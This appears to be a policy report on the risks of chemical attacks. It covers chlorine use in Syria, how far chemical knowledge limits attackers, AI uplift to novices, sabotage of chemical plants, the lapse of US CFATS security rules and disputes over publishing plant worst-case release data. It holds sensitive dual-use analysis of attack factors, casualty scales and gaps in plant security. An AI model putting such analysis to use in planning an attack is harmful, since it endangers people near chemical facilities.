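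The team again tested whether someone had staged the attack. The cylinder's rust, paint and brass valve all carried chemical traces of exposure to chlorine gas, in a pattern that no other single chemical could have produced. The team concluded that faking this pattern would have required highly skilled chemists working with several chemicals. Staging the attack would therefore have taken far more chemical expertise than carrying it out.

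The team also learned that the high command had delegated to operational commanders the authority to use chlorine. It could not establish who gave the order at Kafr Zeita, and it found no sign of a rogue unit. Syrian and Russian aircraft alone controlled the airspace at the time, but the team found no indication that Russia or any other state took part.

Cooperation has since extended to what remains of Assad's chemical weapons programme. The new government says it has facilitated 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Arms Control Today. In August 2026, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*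 (2026) reports that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. On 26 November, the state news agency carried an announcement that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). Inspectors can count bombs and missiles and watch their destruction, but they have no equivalent check on the chlorine at Syria's waterworks, where the safeguard has to be the government's conduct. As of July 2025, Syria had yet to adopt the criminal legislation against chemical weapons that the treaty requires.

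### Sudan and Ukraine

In October 2025 the OPCW's director-general expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Two sets of allegations involve industrial chemicals, and the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence for attacks in Syria.

In May 2025, the US government announced its conclusion that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. The announcement did not name the chemical, but US officials had earlier told the *New York Times* that it appeared to be chlorine. Later that year, journalists at France 24 examined footage of chlorine containers near a refinery north of Khartoum and traced one to a shipment ordered for water treatment. Sudan's government denies the charge. The US published little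 of its evidence, and journalists working from footage cannot collect samples for laboratory testing. The allegation of chlorine use is serious and fairly specific, but it lacks the support that the OPCW's findings give to the Syrian cases.

In Ukraine the alleged weapon is chloropicrin, a soil fumigant that armies used in the First World War and that the treaty lists in Schedule 3. The United States accused Russia in May 2024 of using it against Ukrainian troops, and the Dutch and German intelligence services did the same in July 2025. Russia denies it. In reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from near the front line contained CS, a riot-control agent that the treaty prohibits as a method of warfare. Those reports did not confirm chloropicrin or identify who was responsible, and the case for chloropicrin rested mainly on intelligence that outsiders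 could not check.

### Was chemical knowledge the bottleneck?

An attacker needs a supply of the chemical, a way to deliver it, the intent to use it and enough expertise. One of these is a bottleneck if more of it, with the others unchanged, would have made the attack possible or much worse. The entries below are judgements based on the historical record, and those on expertise are the least certain.

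| Attacker | Supply | Delivery | Intent | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany at Ypres, 1915 | Plentiful | Scarce: long waits for the weather | Divided | Available |
| Armies using phosgene, from 1915 | Scarce at first for the Allies | Improved during the war | Strong | Available |
| The SS at Auschwitz | Plentiful | Not scarce: captive victims | Strong | Available |
| Tamil Tigers, 1990 | A chance find | Scarce | Short-lived | Probably scarce |
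| Iraqi insurgents, 2006–07 | Stolen, then restricted | Available but ineffective | Strong | Probably scarce |
| Syrian government, from 2014 | Plentiful | Plentiful | Strong | Available |
| Syrian armed groups | Partly captured | Scarce: no sign of working aircraft | Uncertain | Uncertain |

If the allegations about Sudan and Ukraine are true, both cases are similar to the Syrian government's, because in each an army had ready access to the chemical and the means to deliver it.

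Syria offers the most useful comparison because the two sides had access to the same chemical. In the report that Ban forwarded, the joint inquiry described chlorine as "available to all parties". The government said about 400 tons of chlorine were at a plant near Aleppo when the Nusrah Front, a jihadist group, seized it in 2012. The inquiry confirmed that someone later moved containers from the plant but could not find out where they went. It attributed chlorine attacks to the government, which had working helicopters, and none to the armed groups. The comparison is imperfect because the inquiry examined only incidents in which OPCW fact-finders had already found chemical use at least likely, and Ja'afari complained that it had ignored attacks on Syrian soldiers. The armed groups may also have been less interested in using chlorine. Still, the difference in means of delivery is large and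 well documented, and there is no comparable evidence of a difference in chemical knowledge.

The inquiry also noted that handling chlorine safely takes expertise and specialised equipment. But workers in the chlorine trade use this expertise every day, and waterworks staff need it too.

Lack of expertise is much more likely to limit attackers who have to make the chemical themselves. The ninth case before the joint inquiry was an attack on the town of Marea in August 2015 with sulfur mustard, a blistering agent with no large commercial market. The inquiry held the Islamic State group responsible, partly because of the group's capability.

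The chlorine bombings in Iraq are the best evidence for withholding knowledge. The insurgents had chlorine, many explosives and people willing to die, but the gas killed few of their victims. Better knowledge would plausibly have made the bombings worse. The insurgents already had the chemistry found in textbooks and safety sheets. If they lacked any knowledge, it was how to weaponise the gas, which they did not learn in more than half a year of practice. Iraq therefore supports withholding weaponisation knowledge, but not removing industrial chemistry or hazard information from a model.

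### The lone novice

Nearly all of these attackers were armies or organised groups, and even the weakest had money, armed members and somewhere to work. The person whom AI developers worry about may have none of these, and may know very little. The Syrian air force did not need to be taught chemistry, but that is not evidence of whether such a person would. The known cases must also understate how often ignorance has prevented an attack, since someone who considered one and gave up because it seemed too difficult would not appear in any history.

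A simple model shows what follows from this. Let *i* be the probability that a person forms a lasting intent to attack, *s* the probability that they then obtain the chemical, *d* the probability that they find a way to deliver it, and *k* the probability that they know enough to succeed, each given the ones before. Then:

P(successful attack) = i × s × d × k

Perfect knowledge would raise *k* to 1, so better knowledge can multiply the total by at most 1/*k*. That is an increase of about 5% for an air force with *k* at 0.95, but a fivefold increase for a novice with *k* at 0.2. With *s* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.1, the novice's chance of success after deciding to attack would rise from 0.6% to 3%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the objection is sound. Knowledge can be unimportant to every attacker in the table and still matter a great deal to a beginner. The objection has a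 limit, though, because even a perfectly informed novice in this example would fail 97% of the time for lack of the chemical or a way to deliver it.

The model treats knowledge as separate from the other factors, which may understate the risk from AI. An AI model could also suggest ways around supply or delivery problems, or encourage someone who was about to give up. Uplift is the added chance of success that a person gains from an AI model, compared with the other sources available to them. A novice might get more uplift from patient help with a plan than from facts about chlorine.

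The few relevant attacks had mixed results. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with sarin in 1994 and 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money. Its members tried to attack a Tokyo railway station with hydrogen cyanide in May 1995, but station staff intervened in time and nobody died. In December 2014, someone released chlorine in a hotel near Chicago during a convention. Nineteen people went to hospital, and all survived. The attacker evidently knew enough to injure people without being part of an army.

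A 2017 plot in Sydney is the closest case to the situation that worries AI developers. Two brothers with little relevant training took instructions from an Islamic State contact abroad, who coached them on building a bomb and then a device to release hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas. Australian police said the chemical device was far from working when they arrested the brothers. However, the arrests cut the coaching short, and one plot is weak evidence of what a more capable adviser could achieve. A developer could try to prevent a model from giving this kind of step-by-step help with an attack while letting it keep the facts about how these gases injure people.

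## Toxic releases caused by attacks on plants and shipments

Attackers who targeted a chemical plant or a train carrying chemicals would not have to obtain the chemicals, as the Tamil Tigers did with chlorine, or carry them to their victims, as insurgents in Iraq did. Industry has already gathered the chemicals, sometimes close to a town, so the attackers would only have to release them.

Release by sabotage means deliberately causing a toxic chemical to escape from the plant, store or vehicle that holds it. It differs from making or buying a chemical to use somewhere else. *Chemical Plant Security* (Schierow, 2005), a report for the US Congress, similarly distinguishes attacking a chemical facility from using one as a source of supplies. One of the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 did the latter, using his job at a chemical company to order ingredients for the bomb. According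 to *Chemical Facility Security* (Shea, 2014), US regulators later treated release and theft as separate threats, but reserved the word "sabotage" for a third category that also covered contamination.

### What accidents show about scale

With one disputed exception, no attack on a chemical plant or shipment is known to have caused mass deaths through a toxic release, so most of the evidence on how many people such a release could kill comes from accidents.

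The disputed exception is the Bhopal disaster, the worst industrial accident in history. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient of its product, over some 90 minutes. The vapour was heavier than air and spread through nearby settlements, many with poor housing, according to *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a 2025 paper on how the body senses irritants. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the Indian government owned 22% of the subsidiary. According to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, the city had zoned the site for light industry. The company had first planned only to mix pesticides there from imported ingredients, but pressure from competitors led it to make the ingredients there too.

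Nobody knows how many people died at Bhopal. The official toll was 2,153 and some unofficial estimates exceed 16,000, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database*. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* gives more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* reports estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and another 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, a 2023 study of children born to survivors, puts the total at up to 30,000. The figures differ partly because they cover periods ranging from days to decades. There was also no reliable count of the people living in the shanty town beside the plant, and many survivors fled and never came back. Even the lowest figure is about twice the number of soldiers most historians think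 died in the first gas attack at Ypres.

In March 1985, Union Carbide's investigators said that water had entered a storage tank at Bhopal "inadvertently or deliberately" and started the reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Water in Tank Blamed for Bhopal Toxic Gas Disaster*. By December the company was suggesting sabotage to an Indian commission of inquiry. The state government replied that the company alone was to blame, partly because it stored "dangerously large quantities" of the chemical, as the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reported.

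The main statement of the sabotage theory is Kalelkar's engineering conference paper, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988). It blamed a disgruntled employee who wanted to spoil a batch of chemicals but did not intend a disaster. CrimeTalk's *Flowers at the altar of profit and power* objects that Kalelkar appeared as an independent consultant but had belonged to a team that Union Carbide organised. The leading alternative is that the water came from routine pipe washing. IChemE describes physical objections to that theory and possible answers to them, and its accident database does not settle whether the cause was error or sabotage.

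Union Carbide had a financial interest in the sabotage theory and commissioned the report that proposed it, so the theory needs more independent support than it has received. Even if the theory is true, the saboteur did not foresee what he would cause. Thousands of people died because of how much the plant stored, how badly it was run and how many people lived next to it. The United Nations University lists the failure of four safety devices, cuts in staff, the lack of an on-site emergency plan and an unprepared community. According to *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, large German and Japanese companies would not keep methyl isocyanate in large tanks. Bhopal is therefore strong evidence that an industrial stock can kill thousands, but it does little to show that an attacker could plan such a result.

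The best-known American chlorine accident was far smaller. On 6 January 2005 two trains collided in Graniteville, South Carolina. Three cars carrying chlorine derailed, and one broke open and released about 60 tons. Brodsky reports 8 dead, 240 injured and 5,400 evacuated. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, counted nine deaths, including the engineer of the moving train. Brodsky's figure may leave out the engineer. In a similar crash in Texas six months earlier, chlorine killed two people, by Brodsky's count, and 50 went to hospital.

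Most industrial accidents do much less harm to the public than either of these. Schierow cites a Wharton School study of 14,500 US facilities that handled hazardous chemicals. Between mid-1994 and mid-1999, about 8% of them reported a total of 1,913 accidents. These killed 33 employees and nobody outside the plants, although more than 200,000 residents had to evacuate or stay indoors. This suggests that leaks seldom become catastrophes, although five years is too short a period to rule out a rare one.

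### Worst-case estimates and real outcomes

Official estimates of the deaths a deliberate chlorine release could cause are much higher than the toll of any chlorine accident. Brodsky cites two. In 2004 the White House's Homeland Security Council estimated that 17,500 civilians could die if attackers released 60,000 gallons of liquid chlorine in a highly populated area. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put the deaths from a "worst-case" release at fewer than 10,000. The two estimates must rest on different assumptions, because a worst case should be at least as deadly as any other scenario for the same kind of event.

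The Council's scenario involves about six times as much chlorine as escaped at Graniteville but nearly 2,000 times as many deaths. The imagined release is therefore more than 300 times as deadly per ton as the real one. A big city is much more crowded than a South Carolina mill town, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

Worst-case estimates are also high partly because of how analysts build them. Analysts usually assume that most or all of the stock escapes quickly and that the weather does little to thin the cloud. They may also assume that people stay where they are, though in practice many leave or shelter indoors. Chlorine also reacts with soil, plants and other surfaces, which remove some of it from the air as the cloud travels, but simple models leave this out.

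Geometry matters too. A plant's worst-case zone is a full circle, because nobody can know in advance which way the wind will blow, but a real cloud covers only a slice of it. If the population is spread evenly and the cloud fills a slice *θ* degrees wide, then:

people in the cloud's path = people in the circle × θ / 360

If the cloud covers a 30-degree wedge of a circle containing 1.2 million people, 100,000 of them are in its path, and many of those would be too far away or too well sheltered to be seriously harmed. According to Schierow, DHS used a wedge instead of a circle when it ranked plants in 2004 and still found two that threatened at least a million people.

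People also misread what the numbers measure. In 2002 the *Washington Post* reported that a classified Army study had found a chemical attack could injure or kill up to 2.4 million people. The Army later explained that this was the number who might seek medical treatment if a large plant in a densely populated area released all its chemicals in the weather most favourable to exposure. Many people who seek treatment after a leak are frightened but unhurt. Hospitals can use the figure to plan for everyone who might come, but it is not a forecast of deaths.

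The US government has run field trials to narrow this uncertainty. In 2015 and 2016, the Jack Rabbit II trials released up to about 20 tons of chlorine at a time on a desert test range while instruments measured the cloud. The organisers wanted the data partly because standard models had predicted far more harm from rail accidents than the accidents caused. The trials confirmed that the gas stays low and is extremely dangerous near its source, so the hazard is real even though the models overestimated the harm. They provided less information about casualties, because no one was in the cloud and a desert has little of the vegetation and few of the buildings that affect a release in a town.

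Bhopal shows that estimates can also be too low. A planner in 1983 who assumed working safety devices, a sparse population and an emergency plan would have predicted far too few deaths. The latest official estimate is hardly more precise than the old ones. In *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), DHS officials estimate that the consequences of an attack using such chemicals could range from deaths at the plant to "the equivalent impact of a nuclear explosion".

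### Is sabotage the main route to mass casualties?

Many security analysts have thought that an attack on industry is the likeliest way for a terrorist to kill large numbers of people with a toxic chemical. The argument has four premises, the last of which often goes unstated:

1. Plants and trains hold far more of a toxic chemical than an attacker could make or carry.
2. The chemical is ready to do harm, so the attacker does not have to synthesise anything.
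3. Attackers can get access to it.
4. If they do, they can make enough of it escape to harm many people before those people reach safety.

An American rail car commonly holds 90 tons of chlorine, and many plants hold more. GAO reported that DHS estimated in 2023 that about 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, and that by 2025 more than 89 million people lived or worked within two miles of facilities using high-risk chemicals.

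The second premise is also true. Brodsky contrasts chlorine with Aum Shinrikyo's sarin, which was impure and crudely spread despite the cult's resources. In 1999 GAO reported that, according to scientific, intelligence and police experts, terrorists "do not need sophisticated knowledge or dissemination methods" to use industrial chemicals such as chlorine.

Access is harder to judge, except for employees, who already have it. In 2000 the US Justice Department called the risk of a deliberate industrial release "both real and credible" and thought many plants were less secure than comparable targets. That judgement predates the September 11 attacks and the federal rules that followed. In a 2004 survey of unionised plants, described by Schierow, workers at nearly three-quarters of the plants believed their employers had improved the systems guarding toxic chemicals.

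The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. An attacker who enters a site may still fail to cause a large release, because plants have safeguards against accidents and some of these would also hinder an attack. Even after a large release, the number of deaths depends heavily on factors the attacker does not control, as the difference between the death tolls at Graniteville and Bhopal suggests. The experts' statement from 1999 is about how little skill an attacker would need and does not establish how often an attempt would succeed.

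The historical record provides little support for the argument. The FBI counted 353 known or suspected acts of terrorism in the United States between 1980 and 2001, and Schierow reports that only a few involved chemical facilities. Criminals tried to cause releases at two American sites in the late 1990s, but both sites held fuels, whose main dangers are fire and explosion. In June 2015 a delivery driver murdered his employer and then attacked an industrial-gas site in south-eastern France that he regularly visited for work. The attack on the site caused no toxic disaster.

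Wars offer a stronger test, because armies have explosives and little fear of arrest. During the Croatian war of the 1990s, attackers struck fertiliser and pesticide plants and a pharmaceutical factory that used ammonia and chlorine. All these sites were near population centres, but none of the attacks is known to have caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. NATO's bombing of a petrochemical complex in Serbia in 1999 caused serious pollution but no mass poisoning. In March 2022, shelling caused an ammonia leak at a plant in north-eastern Ukraine, with one reported injury. The attack that came closest to succeeding was in October 2016, when retreating Islamic State fighters deliberately caused a huge release of sulfur dioxide from a sulfur plant in northern Iraq. Two people reportedly died, and about a thousand needed treatment for breathing problems.

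These cases show that attacking a chemical site, even with military weapons, does not reliably kill large numbers of people. They don't test the argument fairly, though, because workers in a war zone often reduce dangerous stocks before an attack, and many residents have already left. Most of the attackers also probably wanted to destroy a factory or block an advance, and an attacker who wanted to poison a city might act differently.

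The small number of attempts also limits what anyone can infer from them. Suppose twelve attackers had seriously tried to cause mass casualties and all had failed. If each had the same chance of success *p*, the probability of twelve failures would be (1 − p)¹², which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 22%. So twelve failures would not rule out a success rate of one in five, which would be alarming for an event this severe. The stronger evidence against the argument is that so few people have tried. Schierow notes that terrorists still use explosives far more often than chemicals, and those who want to kill many people seem to prefer a method whose results they can predict.

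The argument is therefore right about how bad a release could be, and someone with no chemical training could more plausibly cause mass casualties with an existing stock of chemicals than with a home laboratory. But it does not show that such an attack is likely. Schierow judged the near-term risk of death and injury from attacks on US plants to be low compared with the risk from accidents or from conventional attacks on other targets, and nothing in the record since 2005 clearly contradicts that judgment.

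### The US security standards and their lapse

The United States nevertheless decided that the potential harm justified regulation. In 2006 Congress gave DHS authority over security at high-risk chemical plants, and in 2007 DHS issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). A facility that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 "chemicals of interest" had to report to DHS, which decided whether it was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. High-risk facilities then had to assess their vulnerabilities and write a security plan. DHS approved the plans and inspected the facilities. It could fine a company that failed to comply or, eventually, order the facility to close.

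The 18 standards set goals in areas such as perimeter security, access control and cybersecurity, and left the methods to the companies. Shea explains that DHS could reject a plan for missing a goal but not for lacking a particular measure. This flexibility made the programme popular with the industry, but it also meant that DHS could not require a plant to replace chlorine with something safer.

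CFATS had large gaps from the beginning. Congress exempted drinking-water systems and wastewater plants, many of which use chlorine gas, along with facilities covered by port-security law and several other groups. The programme also relied on companies to report their own chemical holdings. A Texas fertiliser distributor whose facility exploded in 2013 had apparently held enough listed chemicals to be required to report, but it never did, and DHS had not noticed. By late 2014, seven years after the rules took effect, DHS had approved only 900 security plans.

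By 2023 the programme was working much faster. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) reports that it covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities and that inspectors were making about 160 visits a month. Inspectors found a security gap on more than a third of the visits. Murray ran chemical security at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS responsible for CFATS. According to 3E, a firm that sells compliance services, Murray later cited a DHS study that found a 60% increase in security at chemical facilities, though it is hard to say what a 60% increase in security means.

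The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Three days earlier the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick Senate vote. In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice", since companies that had spent years securing their sites would not tear down their fences. He also argued that national rules favour big companies over small ones. Trade associations with many small members disagreed and asked Congress to bring the programme back.

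Paul was probably right about the fences. But CFATS also gave companies something they could not provide for themselves, namely checks of their staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS says it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. Murray wrote that in the first four months of the lapse, companies had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without these checks, and that CISA would "likely" have found a match among them. At the earlier rate, the expected number of matches is:

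36,000 × 13 / 500,000 ≈ 0.94

If matches occur independently, that gives about a 61% chance of finding at least one, so "likely" is fair. At about 9,000 names a month, the same rate implies eight or nine missed matches over the first three years of the lapse. However, a watchlist match means only that a person has a suspected connection to terrorism, and DHS has not said that any of the 13 planned to attack a plant.

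Congress had still not restored CFATS when GAO reported in September 2026. Companies decide what security they need, and CISA offers voluntary help through its ChemLock programme. That help has shrunk because the number of active staff working on chemical security in CISA's two main divisions fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA has cut most on-site assessments, and its draft assessment of risks to the chemical industry is on hold while the administration reviews the policy behind it.

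GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary watchlist checks, which had cost only about $500,000 a year under CFATS. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. No one has measured how the lapse has affected security. CISA has not assessed it, and the old inspection data are no longer in a form that GAO could use. The absence of a known attack since 2023 does not show whether security has suffered, because such attacks were already extremely rare while the programme was running.

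### What an attacker would need to know

AI-assisted hacking is another recent concern for plant owners. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI tools since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. The tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of its data, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that one of them, ARTEX, has been used since at least August against sectors including energy and manufacturing.

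The FBI described break-ins and stolen data but no toxic releases, and controlling a company's office computers is not enough to control its chemical processes. The warning is still relevant because an attacker could learn a great deal about a plant from data stolen there. It also comes at a time when CISA has limited its on-site security testing and its help after cyber incidents, including for chemical companies.

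A saboteur needs to know less chemistry than an attacker who makes a weapon: little more than that the stock is poisonous, which is printed on the label. Knowledge of the particular site, its staff and its equipment matters much more. Employees gain this knowledge by working there, which helps explain why the companies GAO interviewed regarded the loss of staff vetting as their most serious problem.

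Removing chemical knowledge from an AI model would therefore do little to prevent these attacks. A model trained on ordinary text has probably learned a lot about how plants work, since engineers write about leaks to prevent them, but much less about the current state of any single site. Those details are rare in training text and soon go out of date. An AI agent with internet access could search for them on request, so a developer would have to control what the agent does as well as what the model has learned. Some of the details are public because US law requires many plants to estimate how far their worst release could reach.

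## Public hazard references as safety tools and attack aids

Governments and chemical suppliers write hazard references for emergencies such as a leaking chlorine tank, when a fire crew may know nothing about the tank except the markings on its side. Anyone can read most of these references for free, including someone who wants to cause a leak, but they contain little that would help that person. The US government has had more trouble deciding who should see a smaller group of records, which estimate how far a release from a particular plant could reach. Officials have argued about this since the late 1990s.

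### What the references contain

The *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which the US, Canadian and Mexican transport authorities revise every four years, is written for the first people to reach a transport accident, often firefighters or police officers with little training in chemistry. Trucks and rail cars with hazardous loads display a four-digit number that identifies the load, such as 1017 for chlorine. The guidebook's index matches that number to a two-page guide on fire and health hazards, protective clothing, evacuation and first aid. For gases that are poisonous to inhale, a table also shows how far to keep people back in every direction and how far downwind people may need to leave or shelter indoors.

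That table has extra entries for phosgene and hydrogen cyanide "when used as a weapon", listed under their military codes, because responders to an attack may need to clear a different area. A filter that discarded every document mentioning these chemicals as weapons would therefore discard the guidebook.

A safety data sheet covers a single product in more depth. Its 16 sections follow an international format and cover topics including first aid, firefighting, accidental release, storage, protective equipment and toxicology. One section lists materials the product must not touch, in more detail than household labels do. US employers must make the sheets available to workers who may be exposed to the product.

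Exposure limits are concentrations that a crew can compare with a gas detector's reading. The US legal ceiling for chlorine in workplace air is 1 part per million (ppm), and US safety officials consider 10 ppm immediately dangerous to life or health. Emergency limits are for the general public during a rare, short exposure. In one widely used US set, the lowest of three levels marks the onset of discomfort, the middle level marks lasting harm or a reduced ability to escape, and the highest marks a threat to life. These levels are deliberately cautious because the scientists who set them allow for children, people with asthma and others who are more sensitive than average. A fire chief can use them to decide when to move people, but they are a poor way to estimate how many people a release would kill.

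Plume-estimation tools predict where a gas cloud will go. The best known is ALOHA, a free program from the EPA and NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. A user enters the chemical, weather and leak details, and the program draws the zones where the gas may exceed a chosen exposure limit. It runs fast enough to use in an emergency partly because it leaves out complications such as hills and valleys.

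### The first minutes of a leak

In a hypothetical leak from a rail car, the crew stops upwind and well back, and an officer reads the number 1017 through binoculars. The officer looks it up in the guidebook and learns that the load is chlorine and how far back to keep everyone. The officer can then tell the dispatcher which neighbourhoods are downwind. This may take only a minute or two, before anyone has taken a measurement.

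The officer then decides whether people downwind should leave or stay indoors with the windows shut. The guidebook's distance gives the rough size of the area to consider, but the right choice also depends on whether people can get out before the gas arrives. The crew learns from the guide that ordinary firefighting clothing gives only limited protection against the chemical. Meanwhile, the dispatcher calls the shipper's emergency number and asks for the safety data sheet, which the hospital will also want.

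When a hazmat team arrives, it compares detector readings with exposure limits and may run ALOHA to redraw the evacuation zone. By then, the first crew on scene has usually made the most urgent decisions using a paperback guidebook and the chemical's four-digit identification number.

### Facts about a chemical and facts about a place

Almost everything the crew looked up was generic hazard information, which is true of chlorine anywhere. Site-specific information includes how much chlorine a particular waterworks holds, how far its worst release could reach and how many people live within that distance.

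The difference matters for security because only site-specific facts might help an attacker choose a target, though they would not give him access to it. Plume software is generic, but its output becomes site-specific when the user enters a real plant's location and stock. Withholding a plant's official estimate therefore doesn't prevent other people from making a rougher one.

### The Risk Management Program

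The main American collection of site-specific estimates comes from the Risk Management Program, which Congress ordered in 1990, six years after Bhopal. It covers facilities that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance. The threshold is 500 pounds for phosgene and 2,500 pounds (about 1.1 tonnes) for chlorine, far below the 10 tonnes of chlorine at which the EU's Seveso duties begin.

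About 12,000 facilities are in the program, according to Minovi (2026), in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. Each facility must assess its hazards, work to prevent accidents and coordinate its emergency plans with local responders. It must also send the EPA a summary, called a risk management plan, and update it at least every five years.

The most sensitive part of the plan is the offsite consequence information, the plant's official estimate of how far a toxic release could reach and how many people live within that distance. The plant estimates this for a worst case, in which its largest vessel loses all its contents, and for a more likely release. The distance is measured to the point where the gas has thinned to a set concentration. For chlorine this is 3 ppm, which nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting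 harm. The area within that distance therefore includes many people who would survive even if they were directly downwind.

The estimates also help determine how strictly the EPA regulates a plant. According to the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a process qualifies for the least strict requirements only if its worst-case zone contains no public places, such as schools or hospitals, and the process has had no accident with offsite consequences in the previous five years.

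### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

The EPA first planned to put every plan on the internet in full. The FBI and other security officials objected that a searchable national database of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets, and in 1998 the EPA agreed to leave out the offsite estimates. But anyone could still have requested the estimates in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. Congress prevented this in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act.

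The law suspended release of the estimates under the Freedom of Information Act for up to a year while the government did two studies. The Department of Justice (2000) assessed how much internet posting would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and the EPA assessed the benefits of disclosure. The Justice Department's report came out in April 2000, eight months after the law, and informed the regulations that followed.

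The two studies supported different policies. The Justice Department found that assembling scattered public data makes it more useful to criminals for identifying and focusing on possible targets. The EPA concluded that public disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

The regulations of August 2000 were a compromise. Members of the public can read paper copies of the estimates in supervised federal reading rooms, where they may take notes but not make copies. They can see the estimates for any plant whose danger zone reaches the district where they live or work. They can also see estimates for a limited number of other plants. The EPA gives that limit as ten a year, and even at ten a month, one visitor would need a century to read the estimates for all 12,000 plans.

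Fire departments and other state and local bodies can obtain the estimates for official use, but the law forbids officials from publishing a state or national ranking of named plants. Companies may publish their own estimates.

Reading rooms are also hard for residents to reach. The EPA acknowledges that even large states have few of them and that they are generally far from the communities at risk. Residents can more easily use the agency's online Vulnerable Zone Indicator System to check whether an address may lie within a plant's danger zone.

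### From the 2017 rule to the 2026 proposal

Since 2000, the dispute has mostly concerned parts of the plan that Congress did not restrict, such as chemical names, accident histories and emergency arrangements. A January 2017 rule required plants to give this kind of information to anyone within 45 days of a request. Most of the rule's key provisions never took effect, according to EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. In 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the disclosure requirement, arguing that its predecessor had "underweighted security concerns". It relied on the Justice Department's point about assembled data.

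The Biden administration tried a narrower version in 2024. Its rule let people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant request information about it. The EPA chose six miles because 90% of worst-case distances for toxic releases fall within it. Plants would have to provide the information in more than one language and keep a record of requesters for five years, which investigators could check after an attack. The EPA also launched a website, the Public Data Tool, with most of the plan data but not the offsite estimates.

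The second Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule. Minovi, an analyst at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, says the EPA also removed the data tool without notice.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed to end the plants' duty to answer requests and to write the data tool into the regulations instead. The tool would provide the names of regulated substances, their safety data sheets, accident histories, emergency-response information and the dates of planned exercises. Users could search by county or facility name, but the proposal would remove the map and the duty to provide information in several languages. People would have a permanent way to look up a plant without contacting the company, but they would find it harder to locate a plant whose name they don't know. Minovi wants to keep the tool but opposes these limits.

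The EPA suggests that people seek information the tool lacks from their local emergency planning committee, which is responsible for planning for chemical accidents in its district. But in a 2023 survey that the EPA cites, states reported 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so about a third of committees may be unable to respond.

Cost is a weak reason for the change. The disclosure duties account for $12.7 million of the roughly $235–240 million that the EPA expects the whole proposal to save each year. That is a little more than $1,000 a year for each of 12,000 facilities.

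The EPA also asked for views on taking the tool offline permanently, but acknowledged that communities and emergency responders might then lose critical information. It had also warned in 2022 that withholding the data could violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to publish repeatedly requested records electronically.

The proposal does not appear to be final. The comment period closed on 11 May 2026, and the EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* page still called it a proposal on 3 August, as did Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* on 24 September. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), but there was no news of one by early December. The 2024 rule remains in force, but several of the duties that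 the proposal would change do not begin until May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, so the EPA could cancel them before any plant has to comply.

### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting site-specific data has three premises:

1. Attackers use such data, or would if they could get it.
2. They have no good substitute for it.
3. Withholding it from the public would not cost more lives than it saves.

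There is little direct evidence for the first. Schierow mentions reports that chemical trade publications were found in al-Qaeda hideouts, which suggests an interest in the industry but not in any plant's worst-case estimate. Supporters of disclosure reply that nobody has connected public plan data to an attack. In its 2026 proposal, the EPA concedes that it knows of no new data showing such a connection. It also cites a 2021 study by Iaiani and colleagues, who documented 84 intentional incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites. Their database contained no terrorist event in North America's process industries after the 1970s, excluding transport and pipelines.

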